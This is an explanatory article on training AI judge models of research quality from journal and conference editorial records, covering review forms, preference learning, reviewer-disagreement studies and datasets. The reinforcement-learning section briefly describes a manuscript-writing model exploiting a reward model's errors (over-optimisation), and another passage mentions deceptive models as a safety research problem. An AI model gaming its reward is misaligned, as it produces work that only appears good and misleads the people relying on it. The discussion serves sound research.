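# Training AI research judgement on editorial rejections and revisions

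## What editorial records contain and how a model learns from preferences

Most journals and conferences use peer review to choose the research they publish. An editor reads a submitted paper, usually asks two or more specialists to assess it, and then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. The paper's editorial record consists of the submitted and revised versions, the reviews and scores, the decisions, and the authors' replies.

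Machine-learning researchers use such records as training data. In *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace this work from early programs that predicted acceptances and review scores to language models that, from about 2023, read whole manuscripts and wrote full reviews. One aim is to build a judge model, an AI model that picks the better of two pieces of research or rates a single piece. How much a judge model can learn from editors and reviewers depends on how much of their judgement they write down and who can read it.

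### One manuscript's path through review

In an invented example, a hospital team dims the lights at night on a random half of its wards and finds that patients there go home twenty minutes sooner on average. The team sends a manuscript and a covering letter to a famous medical journal. At this point the record consists of those two documents, and only the journal's staff can see them.

An editor turns the paper down within a week without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. The team receives very little text, only a message that the paper does not suit the journal. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* reports that such messages may or may not include a brief reason. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a survey of authors covering 10,580 manuscripts, found that most journals reject more papers after review than before it, but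 journals with an impact factor above nine reject more before review. A journal's impact factor is roughly how often others cite its recent articles.

The team submits the paper to a second journal, whose editor sends it to two reviewers. Review forms vary. PLOS ONE's *Guidelines for Reviewers* describe a form with four questions that take answers such as "Yes", "No" or "I don't know", followed by a free-text report. The report goes into the editor's decision letter, where the authors and the other reviewers can read it. Conference forms tend to include more numerical scores, typically one each for soundness, presentation and contribution, one for the reviewer's confidence, and an overall rating.

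Most journals also give reviewers a box for comments that only the editors can read, and authors often do not see the reviewer's recommendation either. *Transparency in peer review* (O'Brien, Artino and colleagues, 2021) examined 358 reviews at a medical education journal and found that 49% had comments in that box. One reviewer wrote, "Overall, this study does not add anything new, novel, or timely." Another recommended rejection but was open to major revisions if the other reviewers saw something redeeming in the paper, so the recommendation was softer than "reject" suggests. In 80% of the 86 reviews that recommended rejection, the reviewer told the editor nothing of substance that the authors did not also read. That figure somewhat overstates the agreement because it counts reviews with an empty box as matching.

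Suppose one reviewer of the ward-lighting paper wants small changes and the other wants to reject it because twenty minutes would change nobody's practice. The editor has to settle this without counting votes. PLOS's *Assessing reviews and making decisions* tells editors to choose among acceptance, minor revision, major revision and rejection, and to say in the decision letter which comments the authors must address and which they can ignore. Editors may not rewrite the reviews, so the letter is often the only document in which anyone ranks the criticisms. Without it, someone reading the reviews cannot tell which objections are fatal and which are minor.

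Here the editor asks for a major revision. The authors reply to each comment, add an analysis of how long patients slept and drop a claim about saving money. The record now holds two versions of the paper and an explanation of the changes. Almost every successful paper goes through revision. In *A method for the madness*, a survey of authors in health professions education, 337 manuscripts were accepted by the first journal the authors tried, only six of them without revision.

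After a major revision, the editor may consult the reviewers again or decide alone. Here the editor consults them, the doubtful reviewer still thinks the effect is too small, and the second decision is a rejection. The team then submits the paper to a third journal, where reviewers, like those at PLOS ONE, judge whether a study is technically rigorous without requiring a certain level of importance. That journal accepts the paper.

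Resubmission to another journal is common. In the survey of 10,580 manuscripts, 64.8% appeared in the authors' first-choice journal. The rest went to 2.42 journals on average and took 478 days to reach publication. *Too many journals?* points out that editors mostly do not know whether another journal has already rejected a paper, so each new editor usually starts without the earlier record. An exception is a manuscript that moves between PLOS journals, which keeps its reviews. The record of a single paper is thus split among publishers who do not share their files.

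Outsiders can see only part of the editorial record. PLOS ONE publishes a paper's review history if its authors agree. Nature publishes the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies for all research papers submitted since 16 June 2025 that it accepts, as its publisher announced in *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025). The same publisher does not discuss rejected papers, and its editors will not even confirm that they received one, according to *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in its 2026 track for evaluations and datasets, lets authors choose whether to make the reviews of their rejected papers public.

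ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, is the main exception. The schedule for its 2027 meeting made anonymous reviews public on 29 October 2026. Authors could reply publicly and upload revisions until 11 November, and software marked every change from the original. Reviewers and area chairs (the conference's counterpart to editors) then confer in private, and authors learn the decisions on 9 December. Rejected and withdrawn papers stay online with their reviews, and their authors' names are shown after the decisions. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, an independent tally, lists 19,809 submissions to the previous meeting, including 5,343 acceptances, 8,452 rejections, 5,096 withdrawals and 903 desk rejections.

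### Correctness, novelty, significance and taste

The three journals could agree on every fact about the ward-lighting paper and still decide differently, because a paper can be good in one way and poor in another. Correctness is whether the evidence supports the claims. The team randomised its wards and analysed the data properly, so the paper scores nine out of ten. Novelty is how far research differs from what was already known or done. Many groups had studied light and sleep, but in this invented example none had measured length of stay, so the paper scores five. Significance is how much research matters if its claims are right. These claims are right, but an effect of twenty minutes matters to almost no one, so the paper scores two.

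Taste is the ability to tell which research is worth doing before anyone knows its results. It is a trait of people (or judge models) more than of papers, though the choice of a project can show it. Dimming the lights costs almost nothing, and if it had sent patients home a full day sooner, hospitals everywhere could have copied it within a month. By that reasoning the team chose well and deserves perhaps an eight. Another researcher with the same facts might just as reasonably give a four, because earlier sleep studies had already made a large effect unlikely.

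Review forms cover these qualities unevenly. Reviewers following ICLR's 2026 guide consider what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the results are correct and rigorous, and whether the work contributes new knowledge of sufficient value. These questions cover correctness, novelty and significance, but not whether the project was a good bet at the outset, which reviewers would struggle to judge after reading the results. Registered reports come closest to recording judgement before results, because reviewers assess a study's rationale and methods before anyone runs it. But at PLOS ONE, which offers this format, reviewers assess them mainly for soundness.

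### What a machine can check

Human judgement is slow to collect, and reviewers of the same paper often disagree. AI developers would rather do without it, and in some fields they can. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model asked to add the prime numbers below 20. A short program compares the model's answer with 77 and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. For code, the program runs the model's solution on inputs with known correct outputs. Similarly, a proof checker can verify each step of a mathematical proof.

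No such program can determine which of two short poems about a goldfish is better (another of Lambert's examples), or which of two experiments a laboratory should run next. A proof checker can confirm a theorem but not whether it was worth proving. The laboratory could run both experiments and compare the results, but that would use the time and money that good judgement is supposed to save, and it would have to do the same for the next pair.

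The need for such judgement grows as research gets easier to produce. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that AI systems now generate so many hypotheses and manuscripts that the bottleneck in science is moving from producing ideas to deciding which ones deserve attention. An agent that can propose a thousand experiments overnight is not much help to a laboratory that can run only ten, unless it can also pick out the best ones. Reviewers' time is limited too. ICLR now allows each person to be an author of at most 20 submissions because, it says, rapid growth is straining its review system.

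A further difficulty in AI safety research is that some questions have no outcome to check against when the answer is needed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of researchers' preferences between safety proposals, mentions forecasting the risks from AI systems that do not exist yet, and detecting when a model is deceptive, which requires working out what the model believes and intends. If AI systems are to do part of this research, something has to replace that check.

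Editorial records are an obvious candidate for training data on research judgement. Journals publish about 2.5 million articles a year and consider many more, so experts have already judged many papers and often written down their reasons.

### How a model learns from preferences

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before, using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to move the output closer to a target. The methods below differ mainly in the target they use.

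Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce given answers. Gong and colleagues used one of its simplest forms. Each training example paired a research pitch with one of four labels for the paper's publication tier, meaning the rank of the journal in which it appeared. The pitch was a short text that gave the paper's question and theoretical framing but not its methods or results. They had 4,479 such pairs for the field of management. Each training step raised the probability that the model would produce the right label after reading the pitch. The answers can also be much longer than a label. Wu and colleagues describe OpenReviewer, a model whose developers fine-tuned it on 79,000 expert reviews so that it would write reviews.

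Often nobody can supply the right answer, but people can still say which of two answers they prefer. A preference pair is two items with a label for the preferred one. The label is relative, so the preferred item may be the less bad of two wrong answers, as Lambert points out.

A reward model is a judge model whose scores developers use to train another model. The usual way to build one is to take a language model and replace its final step, so that it reads a text and returns a single number. Nobody tells it what the number should be. It has to find numbers that fit the preference pairs, and the link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model. This assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an item is e raised to the power of its score s, the formula becomes

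P(A preferred to B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A scores one point more than B (1 / (1 + 0.37)), and about 95% when A leads by three points.

Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores to fit the editor's recorded choices. Suppose the model scores paper A one point above paper B, and the editor preferred A. The model gave that outcome a probability of 73%, so training widens the gap a little, by an amount proportional to the remaining 27%. If the editor had preferred B, training would narrow the gap by an amount proportional to 73%. Over thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict the choices. This procedure is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation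 to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 means nothing on its own. A reward model trained purely on pairs can show that a paper is probably better than another, but not whether it is good enough to publish. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measure. The scores also reflect whatever separates the preferred items from the others in the data. If editors tend to accept the better-written of two papers, good writing will raise the score, whether or not anyone intended it to.

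Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train a model. The model writes, say, eight research proposals, the reward model scores them, and training makes proposals like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats. Wu and colleagues describe one such system, CycleResearcher, in which a model trained to imitate human review scores supplies the reward for another that writes manuscripts. The weakness is that the writing model gets better at whatever scores well, including things that score well only because of the reward model's errors. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, and developers commonly limit it with a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started.

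## What a rejection or acceptance measures

The hospital team's paper on ward lighting was rejected twice and accepted once, though its main finding never changed. If each decision became a training label, a judge model would get two negative labels and one positive label for the same study. How much this would harm the model depends on what caused each decision and how often other editors and reviewers would have made the same one.

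### What goes into one decision

An editor may reject a paper because a reviewer found an error, the topic does not suit the journal, or the journal has limited space. The editor may also think the result is already known, or new but unimportant. A close decision can depend on luck in the choice of reviewers, or on the authors' reputation if the editor knows who they are.

All of these causes lead to the same label. Suppose two papers are rejected, one because its proof is broken and the other, which is sound, because it was sent to a journal in the wrong field. Training on the label alone lowers the score of both, which is right for the broken proof but wrongly treats the sound paper as bad research. Over thousands of examples a model could partly learn to distinguish the causes, since broken proofs and off-topic papers read differently, but its score would still combine a paper's quality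 with its suitability for the journal.

Editors seldom explain which cause led to a desk rejection. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (Nikolić, 2026) lists the usual criteria as novelty, fit, priority and likely interest.

Even a full written record can suggest the wrong reason for a decision. In *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience*, an area chair describes recommending four papers for acceptance, two of which the conference rejected. The accepted papers had average ratings of 4.5, and the rejected papers had 4.25 and 4. The senior area chairs, who oversee the area chairs, had ranked papers against each other, and the most likely reason for the two rejections is that there were more good papers than places. The program chairs, who run the selection, added a note about the ranking but left the area chair's original summary in place. In training data, each of those two records would pair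 an argument for acceptance with a rejection.

*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts the best-known test of reputation, from 1982. Peters and Ceci took twelve articles that prestigious psychology journals had already published, replaced the authors' affiliations with invented, less prestigious ones, and resubmitted the articles to the same journals. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. The journals rejected eight of the nine papers that went through review, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". Chance, rather than the changed affiliations, could account for much of this result, since a journal that rejects 80% of submissions at random would reject at least eight of nine papers 44% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that editorial decisions are unstable than of what makes them unstable.

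### How often a second committee agrees

A cleaner test is to send the same paper through the same process twice at the same time, as NeurIPS did in 2014 and 2021. In 2014 the program chairs picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 repeat, with 882 papers. Each copy had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, none of whom knew that another copy existed.

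| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee would reverse | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Share of rejections that the other committee would reverse | 17.5% | 14.9% |

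"By chance" means that the committees accept the usual number of papers but choose them at random. Two committees that each accept 22.7% of papers this way will disagree on a given paper with probability 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, which is 35.1%. The real committees of 2021 disagreed about a third less often than that.

The 2021 disagreement rate is slightly low because it counts as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. Excluding them raises the rate to 27%, which is probably too high, since authors tend to withdraw papers with bad reviews, and both committees might well have rejected those. Beygelzimer and colleagues also found 50 papers whose authors replied only to the reviewers who seemed friendlier, but the conference accepted only two of them, so this cannot explain many of the 203 disagreements.

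Rejections look much more reliable than acceptances in these figures, mostly because the acceptance rate is low. A second committee choosing at random in 2021 would have reversed 77% of acceptances and 23% of rejections. The real second committee reversed fewer of each, by the same proportion. The raw rates still matter for a training set, because about half of the papers labelled "accepted" would have been labelled "rejected" with a different draw of reviewers.

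The 2021 committees also mostly disagreed about which papers were best. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or "spotlights", the conference's two marks of distinction, and the other chose 25. Only three papers were chosen by both, compared with about one expected by chance.

After the decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs of disputed papers the other committee's reviews and asked why the committees had disagreed. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline. In 45% the chair stood by their own committee, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Sometimes the two committees had valued the same contribution differently, and sometimes one had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

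All of this is label noise, meaning error in labels that would change if other people judged the same paper. But a reviewer who misses an error in a proof has made a mistake, whereas a borderline paper may have no right decision, in which case neither committee is wrong.

Submissions had grown more than fivefold between the two experiments without any clear change in consistency. The 2021 experiment added about 10% to the committee's work. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates noise with less work by using ordinary ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025. When it simulates two committees of three reviewers each, they disagree about as often as the real ones did in 2021.

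### Agreement among journal and grant reviewers

Journals rarely convene two committees, but they do collect two or more reviews of the same paper. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. One of their measures was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more than chance would have them agree and 1 when they always agree:

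kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa between reviewers was 0.17. If two reviewers each recommend half of the papers they read, they will agree 50% of the time by chance, and 58.5% of the time with a kappa of 0.17. The same formula gives a kappa of 0.34 for the 2021 NeurIPS committees, which should agree more often because each had several reviewers and a chair.

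The 0.17 rests on 26 of the 70 coefficients that Bornmann and colleagues collected, although people often quote it, as Gong and colleagues do, as a summary of all 48 studies. The other 44 coefficients measure how much of the variation in scores the reviewers have in common. Their average was 34%, or 23% in an analysis that gave large studies more weight. Larger studies found less agreement, probably because a small study is easier to publish when its result is impressive, so the lower figure may be nearer the truth. Bornmann and colleagues found no effect of discipline, or of hiding the authors' names, on agreement.

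Grant reviewers also often disagree with one another. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the review procedure of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and examined how 43 reviewers rated a common set of 25 applications. The outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed.

Slides by Carnes and Pier (2017) from the same project compare reviewers' agreement before and after discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 at chance and 1 at full agreement. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. The members of each panel had persuaded each other, but different panels had reached different scores. Three matching final scores on a paper are therefore weaker evidence than they look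 if the reviewers reached them through discussion.

Measures like alpha fall towards zero when all the applications are about equally good, because there are few differences in quality for reviewers to agree on. Low agreement in a single experiment could therefore reflect how similar its applications were. However, another NIH experiment used 48 proposals, half of which had won funding, and its 412 scientists also agreed very little.

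Reviewers may find it easier to agree on what is weak. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. If fundable scores were rare, that alone could again produce part of the gap. Reviewers' expertise made almost no difference to the gap. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they tested, including experience and expertise, had small effects on disagreement. Choosing reviewers more carefully would therefore probably not reduce disagreement much.

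Editors seem more consistent when they screen papers. In *Are scientific editors reliable gatekeepers of the publication process?*, Primack, Descoteaux and colleagues (2019) asked ten editors of *Biological Conservation* to decide independently which of the same 40 manuscripts to send to reviewers. At least seven editors agreed on 29 of the manuscripts, compared with about 14 expected by chance if each decision were a coin toss. The editor-in-chief had already removed papers on the wrong subject, so those don't explain the agreement. This is one journal, but the result suggests that desk rejections need not be the noisiest labels in a dataset, even though they lack explanations.

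### Whether the decisions pick out work that matters later

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so researchers have also followed papers after the decision, usually by counting citations. Citations come from people other than the original reviewers, but they are a rough measure because a convenient method can collect more of them than a deep result. Using them as training labels also raises separate problems.

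On average, the papers that journals accept are better than the ones they reject. Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, matched submissions at four leading economics journals to later citations and found that referees' recommendations strongly predicted those citations. Publication in a famous journal itself attracts citations, but that cannot be the whole explanation because, as *What does peer review know?* points out, papers with better reviews were later cited more even among those the journals had rejected.

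Studies of rejected papers elsewhere found similar results. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* surveyed authors and found that papers with an earlier rejection received 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that papers rejected by one social simulation journal and published in other journals averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for the journal's own articles.

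The evidence on outstanding work is less encouraging. Siler, Lee and Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals published 62. Manuscripts with higher review scores tended to be cited more, but the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited among the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published somewhere, 12 of them without peer review.

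If the journals had picked 62 of the 808 papers at random, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. So the study is no evidence that editors were especially good at recognising the most influential papers, and only weak evidence of a prejudice against them. Fiona Godlee, the BMJ's editor-in-chief at the time, replied that the desk rejections were not necessarily mistakes, because the journal chooses papers largely for their relevance to its readers. An excellent biotechnology study may fall outside its clinical focus.

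In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014. The correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

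Part of that contrast arises because accepted papers all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. But reviewers' separate yes-or-no opinion on whether a paper might have a major impact did correlate with the citations of accepted papers, at 0.16, and their confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers get more citations. The overall score, which seems the obvious label for training a judge model, may therefore hold less information about later influence than other answers on the same review form.

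Neumann (2025) notes in *The Best Rejected Papers* that ICLR rejected the paper on RoBERTa, a language model, in 2020, and that the paper has since received more than 20,000 citations. ICLR also rejected a paper that Neumann had co-written in 2018. It later won the best paper award at another conference, practically unchanged.

### How well a perfect judge could score

Noisy labels limit how good any judge model can appear. Suppose that every paper has a right decision, and that each of two committees reaches it with probability q, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

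P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

The 2014 committees agreed on 123 of 166 papers, or 74%, which gives a q of about 0.85 (0.85² + 0.15² is 0.745). A perfect judge would therefore match one committee's decisions only 85% of the time, and would be marked wrong for the committee's mistakes in the other 15%. If three such committees voted on every paper, the majority would be right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 94%.

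A second committee matches the first just 74% of the time, so agreement between people is a reasonable benchmark for a model but not an upper limit. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses such a benchmark. It calculates from reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences that independent reviewers put two papers in the same order 61.0% of the time. By the formula above, each reviewer would be right about 73% of the time, so a perfect judge could agree with a reviewer 12 points more often than another reviewer does.

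These numbers depend on some generous assumptions, one of which is that all papers are equally hard to judge. If instead 48% of papers were so clear that every committee got them right, and the other 52% were toss-ups, two committees would agree on all of the clear papers and half of the toss-ups, which is again 74%. But a perfect judge would then match a committee only 74% of the time, and a majority of three would do no better, because a majority vote on a toss-up is still random. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since the chairs in 2021 described about half of the disputes as borderline and some of the others as plain oversights.

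The formula also treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections as equally likely. If 26% of papers deserved acceptance, the same share that the 2014 committees accepted, the counts in the table would imply that a committee is right about 84% of the time overall, nearly the same as before. Its rejections would be right 89% of the time, but its acceptances only 69%. A program that rejected every paper would match 74% of the decisions, so a model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test papers were rejected.

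### Noise and shared bias

The remaining assumption is that committees make their mistakes independently. Suppose every committee wrongly rejects the same tenth of all papers, perhaps because those papers use an unfashionable method. The committees agree about those papers, so a consistency experiment would count them as successes. Adding more committees would remove the independent mistakes and raise accuracy towards 90%, but no higher.

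Training a model has a similar effect to adding committees. Most papers have only one decision, but training adjusts the same weights on thousands of papers. Mistakes unrelated to the text raise the scores of some papers and lower those of similar ones, so they largely cancel out over enough papers. But if a mistake correlates with something in the text, it shifts scores in the same direction each time, and the model learns it just as it would learn a sound standard. For example, if reviewers generally disliked novel work, the model would learn to score it lower.

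Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept whichever papers have the most references. Their decisions would be perfectly consistent, but worthless. The same caution applies to AI reviewers. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can be much more consistent than human ones, but this could be because the models share the same habits rather than because they judge papers well.

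Real decisions show signs of shared bias. *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2019) found that male and female referees did not differ in how they assessed papers by women relative to papers by men. Yet the papers by women got about 25% more citations than similar papers by men. If citations are a fair measure of quality, referees of both sexes hold women to a higher standard, and adding more referees would not correct the bias.

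The effect of reputation is harder to interpret. Card and DellaVigna found that papers by highly published authors collect more citations than other papers with the same referee recommendations. This could be because referees are tougher on well-known authors or because well-known names attract citations. The first explanation is the opposite of what people usually take from Peters and Ceci. Editors also gave more weight to the opinions of highly published referees, although these predicted citations no better than other referees' opinions.

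Cortes and Lawrence argue that, if errors are unavoidable, it may be better to make them inconsistently. Another committee can accept a good paper that one rejected by bad luck, but not if every committee misjudges it in the same way. Not all disagreement is error, though. Bornmann and colleagues cite the view that panel members may disagree because they represent different ideas of what good research is. An editor who picks a generalist and a specialist invites this kind of disagreement, and averaging their scores would obscure it.

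Gong and colleagues argue that individually noisy decisions add up to a reliable record, because fields keep selecting and ranking work over decades. Their own human raters hardly agreed, with kappas of 0.03 to 0.05. The citation studies support their claim about the overall record, since rejected papers are cited less on average than accepted ones. But a single paper gets only one decision, or a few if it is resubmitted, and those come from journals with different criteria, so its label is still unreliable.

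A model can still learn a general pattern from unreliable labels, which is all the argument for training on them requires. Gong and colleagues report that their trained models agree with each other (kappas of 0.50 to 0.60) far more than the human raters did. The models could agree because they recovered a standard of quality that noise had obscured, or because they picked up a bias common to the whole field. Gong and colleagues treat a journal's rank as a proxy for how a field judges work, not as a measure of a paper's true quality. Finding out whether a model has learned a standard of quality or a shared bias requires comparing its choices with evidence from outside the editorial record, such as whether other researchers were later able to build on the work.

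## Collecting the records and finding what is missing

A judge model can learn only from editorial decisions that its developers can see, which are a small and unrepresentative share of the total. Most journals keep their rejections private, and machine learning, which has the fullest public record, is not typical of science.

### The main collections

Most datasets of peer reviews come from OpenReview, a website where conferences run their reviewing and make much of it public. *An Analysis of Tasks and Datasets in Peer Reviewing* (Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues, 2024) examines 53 datasets, of which 37 drew on OpenReview and covered machine learning or language processing. Thirty-five included reviews from ICLR, which publishes its rejected papers. Researchers tended to download the same reviews again instead of reusing an existing dataset, and their counts differ. For ICLR 2017, some report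 427 submissions and others 490. Staudinger and colleagues suspect inaccurate reporting, though duplicates and workshop papers may also contribute.

PeerRead, from 2018, was one of the first large ready-made collections. It has 14,700 drafts but only 10,700 reviews, and most of the drafts have no review. NLPeer combines reviews from language-processing conferences with others from F1000Research, a platform that publishes papers before they are reviewed. MOPRD covers five sciences through the journal PeerJ and includes the first manuscript, its revisions, the reviews, the authors' letters and the editors' decisions. *The Best Rejected Papers* introduced the SNOR dataset, which links 38,262 ICLR and NeurIPS submissions to their public versions and adds citation counts and 462,995 comments from the review process.

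Two journals provide much of the public record for the natural sciences. Nature Communications publishes reviewers' reports and authors' replies, but only for papers it accepts. Since 2023, the biology journal eLife has published every paper its editors send to reviewers, along with the reviews and a short assessment in fixed terms, though the editors still turn away most submissions before review. The terms for significance are landmark, fundamental, important, valuable and useful, and those for strength of evidence are exceptional, compelling, convincing, solid, incomplete and inadequate. The ward-lighting study might be rated "useful" with "convincing" evidence, which is more informative than a rejection because it separates the study's importance from its correctness.

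ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a reviewing system that several language-processing conferences share, collects reviews that reviewers donate. Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, points out that ARR keeps a paper's first draft and final version, and its review scores from before and after the authors' reply.

In the table, CC BY is a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the material if they give credit. NC excludes commercial use.

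| Source | Field | Period | Rejected papers | Manuscript versions | Authors' replies | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR on OpenReview | Machine learning | 2013 onward | Yes | Usually the latest only | Yes | CC BY 4.0 |
| SNOR | Machine learning | 2017–2025 | ICLR: yes; NeurIPS: if authors agree | Abstracts and links | Yes | CC BY 4.0 |
| ACL Rolling Review | Language processing | 2024 onward (current rules) | If donated, after two years | First and final | Yes | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
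| PeerRead | Machine learning, language processing | To 2017 | Some | First | Mostly no | Mixed |
| NLPeer | Language processing; other fields through F1000Research | To 2022 | Few | Several | Mostly no | Creative Commons, varies by part |
| MOPRD | Biology, chemistry, computer science, environment, medicine | To about 2022 | No | First and revised | Yes | Not public in 2024 |
| Nature Communications | Natural sciences | 2016 onward | No | Final | Yes | Mostly CC BY 4.0 |
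| eLife | Biology and medicine | 2023 onward | No accept-or-reject decision after review | Each public version | Yes | Mostly CC BY 4.0 |

### How the gaps distort training

Nature Communications publishes reviews only for papers it has accepted. Developers have trained a model called FirstPass on these reviews, but a model trained only on them would have no examples of objections that led to a paper's rejection.

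Selection can also create patterns that do not exist in the research. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, of which 25 are both novel and rigorous, 25 only novel, 25 only rigorous and 25 neither. Novel papers are as likely to be rigorous as the others. The journal then accepts every paper with at least one of the two qualities. Half of the 50 novel papers it publishes are rigorous, while all 25 of the other published papers are. A model trained on the published papers would learn that novelty is a sign of weak methods, and would wrongly apply this to new submissions.

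Partial release, as at NeurIPS, causes a different problem. If a conference accepts 25 of 100 papers and authors agree to release ten of the rejected ones, the acceptance rate in the public data is 71%. A developer who knows the true rate can correct this by counting each public rejection 7.5 times. But weighting cannot recover the other 65 papers, and if those were the weakest, the model will get little practice at recognising weak work.

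SNOR probably has the same bias, because it omits submissions if its author couldn't find a public version elsewhere, and most of these were rejected or withdrawn. Withdrawals are a problem in ICLR's own record too, where they made up about a quarter of 2026 submissions. Dropping them removes many papers that authors gave up on after bad reviews, but labelling them all as rejections would include some withdrawn for other reasons.

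Developers face a similar choice with desk rejections. Using them as negative examples penalises sound papers that were sent to the wrong journal, but leaving them out means the model isn't trained on the kind of work that editors reject immediately. This gap could matter a great deal for a model meant to filter proposals from AI research agents, since many of those proposals may be similar to that work.

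Work that nobody submits leaves no editorial record. The hospital team chose to study lighting over other projects it could have run, but no editor saw those alternatives. Taste involves comparing a project with what the same people could have done instead, while editors compare finished projects by different people. Researchers also often abandon studies that find nothing, so submissions contain too many ideas that worked, and a model trained on them may overestimate how often such ideas work.

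The shortage of public reviews outside machine learning has a more predictable effect. A model trained mostly on ICLR reviews may mark down papers that don't compare their method with several others on standard tests, even in fields like history where that standard doesn't fit. Gong and colleagues avoided this problem in management research by using journal ranks, but these don't come with written reasons.

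Even ICLR's record omits much of the reasoning. Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that public data rarely show why a reviewer changed a score, which part of a reply settled an objection, or how an area chair weighed conflicting evidence. A model trained on such data can imitate the outcome without learning how people reached it. *Position* suggests asking reviewers, as they change a score, which sentence or argument persuaded them. It also suggests collecting private discussions, but only if everyone involved opted in at the start.

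### What access to confidential reports involves

Researchers can ask a publisher for the missing rejections. Eve, Gadie and colleagues (2022) had unique access to PLOS ONE's database of reviewers' reports, which they describe in *Reviewing the Reviewers*. PLOS tells reviewers that it may use their reports for research into peer review and lets them opt out, so the project did not have to ask each reviewer for permission.

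The terms were still strict. PLOS removed names and email addresses from the reports before handing them over, and left out any record that involved a member of the team. The researchers kept the files on encrypted disks and never sent them by email or put them in cloud storage. They could not quote a report unless they redacted it or changed its subject, and at the end they destroyed their copy. Anyone who wants to check the results has to apply to PLOS for the data.

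The reports also came without labels, so three research assistants read 78 of them together and sorted their 2,049 statements into about 40 categories. One category was for remarks on a study's significance, which reviewers made even though PLOS ONE does not select papers for it. Eve and colleagues then trained a program to do the sorting, but it did not reach acceptable accuracy, as they had expected. Current language models would probably sort much better, but they would make the confidentiality terms harder to keep. A language model can memorise passages of its training text, so destroying the files would not be enough if the trained model were kept.

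### Permission to train on a review

Copyright normally belongs to whoever wrote a text, so reviewers own their reviews and authors own their manuscripts unless they have signed the rights away. A dataset that contains reviews and manuscripts needs permission from both groups.

ARR explicitly asks for consent to share papers and reviews. According to its data-collection project, ARR-DC, authors decide at submission whether to donate their paper and its reviews, and can change their minds during the review process. Reviewers license their reviews for one round or for all future ones. ARR releases the data on accepted papers immediately but holds back the rest for two years after submission. Training data from the latest ARR release therefore includes recent acceptances but not the rejections from the same period.

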